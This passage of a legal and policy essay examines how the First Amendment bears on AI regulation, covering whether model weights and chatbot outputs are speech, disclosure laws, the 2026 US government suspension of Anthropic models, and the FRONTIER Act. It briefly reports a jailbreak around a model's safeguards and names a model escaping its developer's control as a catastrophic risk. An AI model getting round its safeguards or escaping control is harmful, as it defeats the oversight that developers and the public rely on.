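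- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most laws that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint. The government must have a compelling reason and no less restrictive way of achieving its aim. Most laws fail.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to laws aimed at something other than the message, such as what a computer program does, and to many rules on commercial speech. The government needs a substantial reason and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.
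- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement, applies to some rules that make a business disclose facts about what it sells. The facts must be uncontroversial, and the duty must be reasonable and not too burdensome.

A law that regulates only conduct, such as how a factory stores chemicals, usually needs no more than a rational purpose.

### Are model weights speech?

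The leading case on publishing code began in the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The rules required him to get a licence first, so he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

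The panel held that source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, can be protected speech. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a government restriction imposed before publication. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the scheme failed because it gave officials boundless discretion and guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor court review. But the panel stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999). Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, wrote that source code also serves to control computers, a function the First Amendment does not protect (IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*).

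This opinion is not settled law, though people often cite it that way. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing could take place. The case ended a few years later on a technicality, without a final appellate verdict, according to the news outlet SAN (2026).

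Two other appeals courts soon took up the same problem, and their rulings still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said courts should also weigh what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was partly speech. It still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it communicated.

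Model weights are harder to see as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of model licensing, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, a laboratory could publish a paper explaining exactly how it trained a dangerous model, and the government could still stop it from releasing the weights.

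An essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" and to get strict scrutiny, because they model expressive activity and are made from it. The essay acknowledges that this is contestable. Being made from speech seems a weak reason, since a table of word frequencies is made from speech too. Open developers have a better argument in cases about the tools of publishing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech. If people increasingly write and learn with models, a law that singled out models for special burdens might meet the same objection.

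No court has ruled on whether weights are speech. A court that followed *Corley* could avoid a sweeping answer by assuming that weights are partly expressive and applying intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what the model can do. The government would then have to show that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it in a direct and material way. Evidence on marginal risk would therefore matter a great deal. A rule that stopped an American company from publishing a model would be hard to defend if an equally capable Chinese model were already free to download, but much easier to defend if the new model could do something no open model could.

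A ban on Chinese models would raise a slightly different problem, because Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, mainly because of the data the app collected. A model running on an American company's computers doesn't have to send any data to China, so the government would need another reason for a ban, such as hidden flaws in the model.

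Export and sanctions rules already include some of this protection. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that export rules exempt widely disseminated software and sanctions rules exempt existing "informational materials", and says both exemptions reflect First Amendment values. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

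### What a licence to publish would need

If weights were protected, the government could still require a licence in some circumstances, but it would have to design the scheme carefully. The model for this is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before anyone showed them. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a censorship scheme must have three safeguards:

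1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and serve only to keep things as they are.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Other cases add that the standards for refusing permission must be narrow, objective and definite, so that officials can't reject speech just because they dislike it. However, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit scheme that ignores the content of speech doesn't need all the *Freedman* safeguards, but does need adequate standards and a way to challenge decisions in court. A government that licensed model weights would argue that its scheme ignored content because it looked at what a model could do. Opponents would reply that a model acts mostly by producing text, so officials would in effect be judging content.

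In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible even for someone who doubts that weights are speech. Protections such as deadlines and published standards would burden the government little. Without them, a court could strike down the scheme just when it was needed, if it gave weights more protection than the scheme's designers had expected. The safeguards would also partly address the fear that officials will use a safety power for political ends.

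Existing proposals partly meet this standard. Representative Gottheimer's bill does fairly well on promptness because it sets the government a deadline. Its main weakness is that it lets the National Security Agency make largely binding recommendations, a power that would need a narrow legal standard. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are temporary and come with a quick hearing, but the developer has to go to court to challenge them. Under the strictest reading of *Freedman*, the government would have to go to court to keep them in force. A rule that delayed open release until defenders were ready, with no fixed end date, would do worst.

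These ideas could have been tested in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two models. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or licensing system. But SAN reports that the company that sued over the order made no First Amendment claim and relied on narrower arguments about what export law covers.

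### A model's answers, and whose speech they are

A chatbot's answer looks much more like speech than a file of weights does, but it isn't obvious whose speech it is. The model has no constitutional rights, but the developer and the user do. The developer may have shaped the answer through training, and the user may be using the model to write something or to learn. Each of these grounds for protection has some support in case law.

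Developers rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere merely to produce what it considers a better balance of views. A developer that trains its model to avoid certain answers can argue that it is making similar choices.

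The comparison is imperfect because a platform selects from posts that already exist, while a model produces sentences its developer has never seen. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes a protected choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to decide what is hateful. Lower courts are still working out how far *Moody* reaches. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that it infringed their rights (Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*).

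The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and she sued the company behind it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question.

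TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues from both the user's right to information and the developer's right to editorial control. The user's right seems the stronger basis. A person reading an explanation of tax law has much the same interest in it whether a human or a machine wrote it, and a government that could freely ban machine-written criticism of itself could censor very effectively.

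Salib (2024), a law professor, disagrees. He argues that AI outputs belong in less protected categories of First Amendment law, which would give legislators wide but not unlimited freedom to write safety rules. He fears that if AI outputs were fully protected, a court might strike down rules meant to prevent catastrophes. He also reports that Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, expects an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine to protect AI outputs and sees this as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Salib's concern is serious, but a law against helping someone build a weapon could stand if courts ruled that AI outputs are speech, since some laws survive even strict scrutiny.

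Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has brought two cases that could have produced clearer answers. In April 2026 it challenged a Colorado law requiring developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to redesign or retrain its Grok model to express the state's view of fairness. The Justice Department joined the case, but its complaint concerned equal protection, not speech. Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), which left little for a court to decide.

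In the other case, xAI is challenging a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI says the ban restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. The Justice Department has backed this challenge too (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed. Neither case has yet produced a ruling on whether, or when, a model's answers are protected speech.

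### Making companies disclose

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak, so a transparency law that requires developers to publish a safety framework can raise a constitutional problem even though it doesn't restrict what they or their models may say. Much depends on whether the law requires a company to state facts about its product or to give its opinion on a contested subject.

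The clearest warning to states is the Ninth Circuit's September 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company take positions on controversial subjects and reveal its views about which posts belonged in which category. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce that part.

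A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that this made companies judge other people's speech and reduce the supposed harm. But it added that requiring companies to measure and report other kinds of risk from their services might not be a problem. A report on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent seems closer to those other risks.

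xAI is now testing how much protection AI companies have from disclosure. In December 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, which makes developers post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. These include who owns the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and was an indirect attempt to influence what its models said.

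In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. Bernal found nothing in the law suggesting that California meant to control the models' answers.

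The ruling is a limited win for the state. Bernal thought the *Zauderer* test might fit the facts, but he declined to use it because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. He instead used intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state to satisfy. He also said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary.

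xAI appealed and wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test available. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency duties in SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits that could hold up such laws. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

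### Three duties compared

These cases suggest very different prospects for three duties that people in this debate sometimes lump together as AI safety.

| Duty | What the state controls | Likely test | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for weapons assistance | What the developer does in its laboratory | Rational purpose | Safest |
| Publish a safety framework | What the developer must say about its own safety work | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | Probably good |
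| Prevent "misinformation" | What the model may tell its users | Strict scrutiny | Very poor |

The duty to test is legally safest because it doesn't stop anyone from saying anything, and the developer can still publish the model whatever the result. A company might object that the law singles out one subject, but a duty to measure what a product can do seems much like requiring carmakers to crash-test their cars, which doesn't regulate what they say about them.

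If a bad result blocks release, however, the test becomes part of a licence, with all the problems described above. The government would still have a fairly strong case, at least for the worst weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice and training, even though the people who wanted to give it planned to teach only peaceful methods. Preventing mass casualties is as compelling an interest as any. A law would be easier to defend if, like SB 53, it excluded risks from information already available to the public, since restricting that information would bring no benefit.

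One precedent dates from 1979, when a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a magazine, not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. A government trying to stop the release of model weights could also end up dropping its case if a foreign laboratory published similar ones first.

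A duty to publish a safety framework is somewhat more open to challenge. SB 53 asks a developer to describe its own tests and safeguards, not its opinions about politics, so it is much closer to the drug-price laws than to *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It also leaves most of the content to the developer. But the argument that worked for AB 2013, that disclosure helps customers choose, is weaker here. A business buying a chatbot may not care about the remote chance that a model escapes its developer's control, and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use concern models that customers may never see. California would probably have to rely on public safety instead, which is a weightier interest than consumer choice but makes the framework look less like ordinary commercial speech. A developer could also argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea and that the state is making it endorse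 one side. No court has yet decided whether SB 53's framework duty is valid.

The duty would be legally riskier if legislators dictated the framework's contents. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems. A state could more safely require a company to publish such a document than dictate the values in it.

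A duty to prevent misinformation would be very hard to defend under the First Amendment. Officials would have to decide which claims about elections, medicine or history were false, and a cautious developer would suppress true but disputed claims as well. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. In October 2024, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive AI-made election content. Under *Moody*, the state may not adjust private speech just to improve the balance of views. A weaker duty, only to report how a company handles misinformation, would be close to the law the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp.* A state can still punish specific harmful lies, such as fraud and defamation.

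A developer could escape a misinformation law by showing that it targets speech, but a court might decide that chatbot answers get little protection. That ruling would make it easier for legislators to write rules about nerve agents, but also about politics. Free-speech critics therefore have good reason to care how courts classify model outputs, even if they do not object to the present frontier laws.

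### Threats and retaliation

The First Amendment also limits what officials can do without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. An official who threatened a developer with an investigation unless its model stopped criticising the president would probably violate this rule. Officials may still try to persuade companies, though persuasion is often hard to distinguish from a threat.

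It can also be hard to find somebody able to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court threw out a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had made their posts disappear and would keep doing so. A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, since she can't easily know what the model would have said without the pressure. The developer could sue more easily but might prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

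Anthropic sued in 2026 after the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and had defended its position in public. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and related orders. She accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, but wrote that going further appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation" (Brown, 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). In August the court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

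Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* cautions that the government may appeal and that the federal appeals court in Washington, which has a related case, may reach the opposite result. That court had already refused an emergency request to suspend the label, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran. According to SAN, a group of organisations supporting Anthropic had argued that forcing Claude to express ideas its developer rejects would be compelled speech. But the California ruling concerns the company's own statements about AI policy and doesn't settle whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech.

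## How the US government has used its power over models

Free-speech critics fear that officials who can stop a dangerous model will use that power for other ends. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped or slowed several models without any law written for the purpose, so this fear can now be compared with what the government has done. Most of its actions concerned what a model could do, but a smaller group, which began a year earlier, concerned what models say.

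### The refusal over Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let only a limited group of companies use Claude Mythos, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software. It wanted to admit more, but the White House told it not to, according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a newsletter post by thezvi that relays press reports. Whether the White House had any legal authority over the decision was unclear to thezvi, and the question was not tested because Anthropic complied.

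The reason is also unclear. Officials may have worried that wider access would help attackers. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to include key European companies, and thezvi wondered whether the White House was punishing Europe. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent. He argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with good connections.

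### Eighteen days in June

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June the company received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government cited national security authorities and ordered it to suspend access to the two models for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company suspended access for all its customers.

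The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the finding came from Amazon, and that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

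Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check the company's claims. Anthropic also reasonably objected to the standard for a recall. It doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly every new release would be stopped.

Private talks ended the dispute. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 28 June and lifted the controls on both models two days later. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. The last commitment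 gives officials an informal say in releases long after the original concern has gone.

### Choosing OpenAI's customers

The government treated OpenAI similarly that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, with the government approving each customer. Lutnick pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even this limited release, SAN reports. The stated reason was the model's advanced capabilities, and the only legal basis was OpenAI's consent.

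OpenAI later released the model but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The process was hard on companies outside the preview, which had to compete with those inside it. A three-person startup, unlike a large bank, probably has nobody in Washington who can ask for approval. Even without a safety law, the process burdened small companies in the way that opponents of such laws warn about.

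### Voluntary review and a one-page accord

The administration also wanted a more regular process. In May, officials considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, according to the National Law Review (2026).

The executive order Trump signed in June was much milder. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes it as a request that laboratories voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, which the White House dropped after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. AI Central concluded that laboratories kept full control over when to release their models, but the export directive issued the same month showed that the government could override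 that control.

The testing framework that officials showed companies in August was voluntary too. The Cato Institute objects that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as breaking them.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the accord's main commitments as internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, to make sure that models act as intended. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. By early December the accord was still voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

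In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's role carried or whether it included reviewing models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

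The group soon told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael threatened further export controls in an interview with The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. His threat gives companies good reason to treat a voluntary commitment as compulsory.

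### What officials did about models' answers

The administration's first action on speech was a purchasing rule. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy language models only if they were truthful and ideologically neutral. He said the order was needed because developers had sacrificed accuracy to ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. He relied on the government's freedom to decide what it buys.

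The order covered only models sold to the government, and it stated that officials should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a developer might change its model for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate federal version.

Members of Congress have mostly written letters. Representative Jim Jordan's request to 16 technology companies, described earlier, relied on Congress's power to investigate, which lets a committee demand documents but not dictate a model's answers. Jordan was asking about pressure from the Biden administration, so his letters were as much a check on censorship as a form of pressure on the companies.

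A letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a more direct result. In October 2025 she complained to Google that its open model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her, and accused the company of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, though developers could still use the model in other ways. Google had good reason to act, since the allegation was false and damaging, but the episode also shows how quickly a company may respond to a politician who has no power to give it orders.

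The FTC's proposal of July 2026 could affect far more people. The agency enforces a law against deceptive business practices, which covers statements, omissions and practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to a purchase. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement applying this law to AI companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Ferguson described the problem as "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

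The FTC's proposal grew out of a December 2025 order in which Trump asked the agency to address state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". Earlier FTC cases about AI were mostly about false claims of what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposal also covers how a company designs its model.

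Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the commission's view that a company probably deceives people if it steers a model away from the goals its users set or reasonably expect, unless it gives adequate disclaimers. With such disclaimers, a developer could presumably sell an openly conservative or progressive chatbot. The proposal therefore threatens speech less than a demand for neutral answers would.

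It is hard to decide what users reasonably expect. If a chatbot gives a cautious answer about abortion, one user may find it careful and another biased, and FTC officials would have to decide whose expectations were reasonable before they could call the answer deceptive. The wording could even apply to safety measures. A developer that quietly made its model give worse answers about dangerous chemistry would be steering it away from the user's goal, though the FTC probably did not intend to cover this.

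The commission can't yet punish anyone under the proposal alone. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains, and the commission would still have to prove deception in each case. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

### How far the fear of abuse holds up

The government announced no political conditions with any of its actions on dangerous capabilities. It restricted models that were unusually good at hacking, and it treated OpenAI much as it treated Anthropic, which makes a purely political motive less likely. No known example supports the claim that officials have already used safety powers to change how models answer political questions.

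The weaker claim, that officials could do so easily, has much better support. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for retaliation when the June directive arrived. Another department issued the directive and gave a different reason, but the company could hardly tell whether the earlier dispute had played a part. Its promise about future releases also gave it a lasting reason to keep officials happy.

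The two groups of actions are also moving closer together. Trump's 2025 order left the private market alone, but a year later the FTC was proposing to police models' answers in that market. Ferguson now helps run the group that deals with dangerous models while chairing the FTC, which wants to pursue ideological bias. The accord doesn't require him to keep the two jobs separate, though he can.

Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's actions and won, so Cato goes too far in saying that a company can't turn to the courts when the executive doesn't publish its reasons. Cato's claim fits export controls better, because the main export statute exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A customer has sued over the June directive, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation.

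### Whether the missing statute caused the problem

thezvi blames the improvisation on the lack of preparation. Opponents had defeated proposals for orderly rules, he argues, so the administration had to invent its own in a hurry once Mythos appeared. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the June directive. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

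Some critics of regulation partly agree. An Abundance Institute analyst quoted by thezvi warned that requiring approval before release would slow innovation, raise barriers to entry and invite abuse under any president, but he still wanted Congress to settle the matter with a national framework. Both sides can prefer a statute to phone calls from the White House and still disagree about whether the law should let the government block a model.

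The record supports the argument only in part. The June directive rested on existing law, but export law, as the government used it, required neither a published test for when a model was too dangerous nor a prompt hearing. A new statute with the same gaps would do little good. The administration might also have ignored a careful process, since its policy depended heavily on who was in charge. The New York Times, as quoted by thezvi, linked the change of course in May partly to David Sacks giving up his duties.

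The Defense Department case is the best evidence that legal limits help. The court had constitutional rules to apply, and a judge temporarily blocked the department's actions within weeks. In the export directive case, Anthropic had no comparable standard to rely on and made promises instead. Two cases aren't proof, but they suggest that a law with a clear test, a deadline, written reasons and a real appeal would protect a company better than goodwill.

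### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Congress could set those limits in several ways. The table compares the June directive with the FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders, using the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Limit | June directive | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | None published | Preliminary decision that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Full finding of the same risk |
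| Reasons | No details in the letter | Preliminary basis, given to the developer and Congress | Written facts and reasons, published with redactions |
| Duration | Lasted 18 days | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Hearing | Private talks | Decision within 30 days of a request | Follows the provisional stage |
| Court | Limited under export law | None before a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Fast review by a federal court in Washington |

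The test of imminent catastrophic risk would be the biggest improvement. If Anthropic described the June jailbreak correctly, the Secretary of Commerce would find it very hard to justify saying it met that test. The Secretary would also have to tell the developer how to fix the problem, if it could be fixed, and lift the order once the risk had passed.

The early stage gives much weaker protection. An order like June's could begin and end within 18 days without any court reviewing it, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. The exception for constitutional claims covers arguments that this section of the bill, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly cover a developer who accepts that the law is constitutional but says a particular order was retaliation for the developer's opinions. Courts are usually reluctant to read a statute as barring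 such claims, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and would let developers sue over violations. This is an unusually strong limit on the executive, but it applies only if catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official might escape it by saying that an export order was about foreign access or some lesser danger. It would be safer to cover every order that suspends a frontier model on security grounds, with narrow exceptions for the government's own purchases and ordinary sanctions.

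Under the bill, the government could still choose a model's customers. An emergency order could limit access for "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could let a model reach only approved companies. The difference is that a final order would be public and a court could review it. Small companies would benefit more if Congress also required published criteria for access.

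An order would normally cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. So a startup that had independently downloaded and adapted an open model would probably be free to keep using it, while one that rented the model from its developer would lose access at once.

These safeguards also need staff. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the new office's many jobs, from licensing assessors to reviewing incident reports, and argues that the bill hardly provides for the office itself. An office without enough technical staff might miss a real danger, or advise the Secretary to act on a weak report like the one Anthropic described.

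### The Senate draft and a judge's order

The Senate negotiators' plan is harder to judge because they have published no text. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' account of a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power to give officials and disagreed about who should run the tests.

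A right to go to court gives a company little protection unless the judge has a clear standard to apply. If officials only had to call a model "unsafe", the company would have trouble proving them wrong. The final text would need to specify how likely and how large a harm must be to justify a block, how long the block could last, and whether the government must show its evidence.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter arrangement in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be near-term, on the usual catastrophic scale, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

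Requiring a judge's approval to stop a model would give a company the best protection against political misuse, since an official would have to persuade someone independent. It would also suit Anthropic, which would be much harder to shut down. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would need technical help to assess a warning that a model was about to cause a disaster. Congress could allow a brief order, perhaps for 72 hours, before the judge ruled, and require the government to go to court to extend it.

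Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that he and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still had no bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

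Trump may not welcome a law that limits his discretion. If he vetoed one, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. According to the results Lau and colleagues report, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so to override a veto they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them if everyone voted.

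## One national rule or many state laws

Even a federal bill that met every objection so far would have to settle what happens to state laws. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption, and both startups and large AI companies want it to. Many safety advocates and state officials oppose this, largely because the states are the only American governments that have passed frontier AI laws.

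### Why companies want a single rule

Every new state law costs a startup something, even if the law turns out not to apply, because somebody has to read it. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spent two hours on each of the 131, the bill would be about $105,000, or 5 percent of a $2 million budget. (This is an illustration, and a sensible lawyer would dismiss many of them from the title.)

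A large company can easily afford lawyers, but it can't sensibly build a different model for each state, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for the whole country. The company would rather negotiate once, with Congress, and get a rule that no state can tighten later. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups for large technology companies, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed a June 2026 draft with a preemption clause.

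There is also a good argument from principle that catastrophic risk belongs to Congress, if any part of AI policy does. Developers sell frontier models nationwide, and a pandemic or a large cyberattack wouldn't stop at a state border. Supporters add that delay makes preemption harder. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), pointed out that state laws differ, so "the longer you wait, the harder it gets".

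### Why states and safety advocates resist

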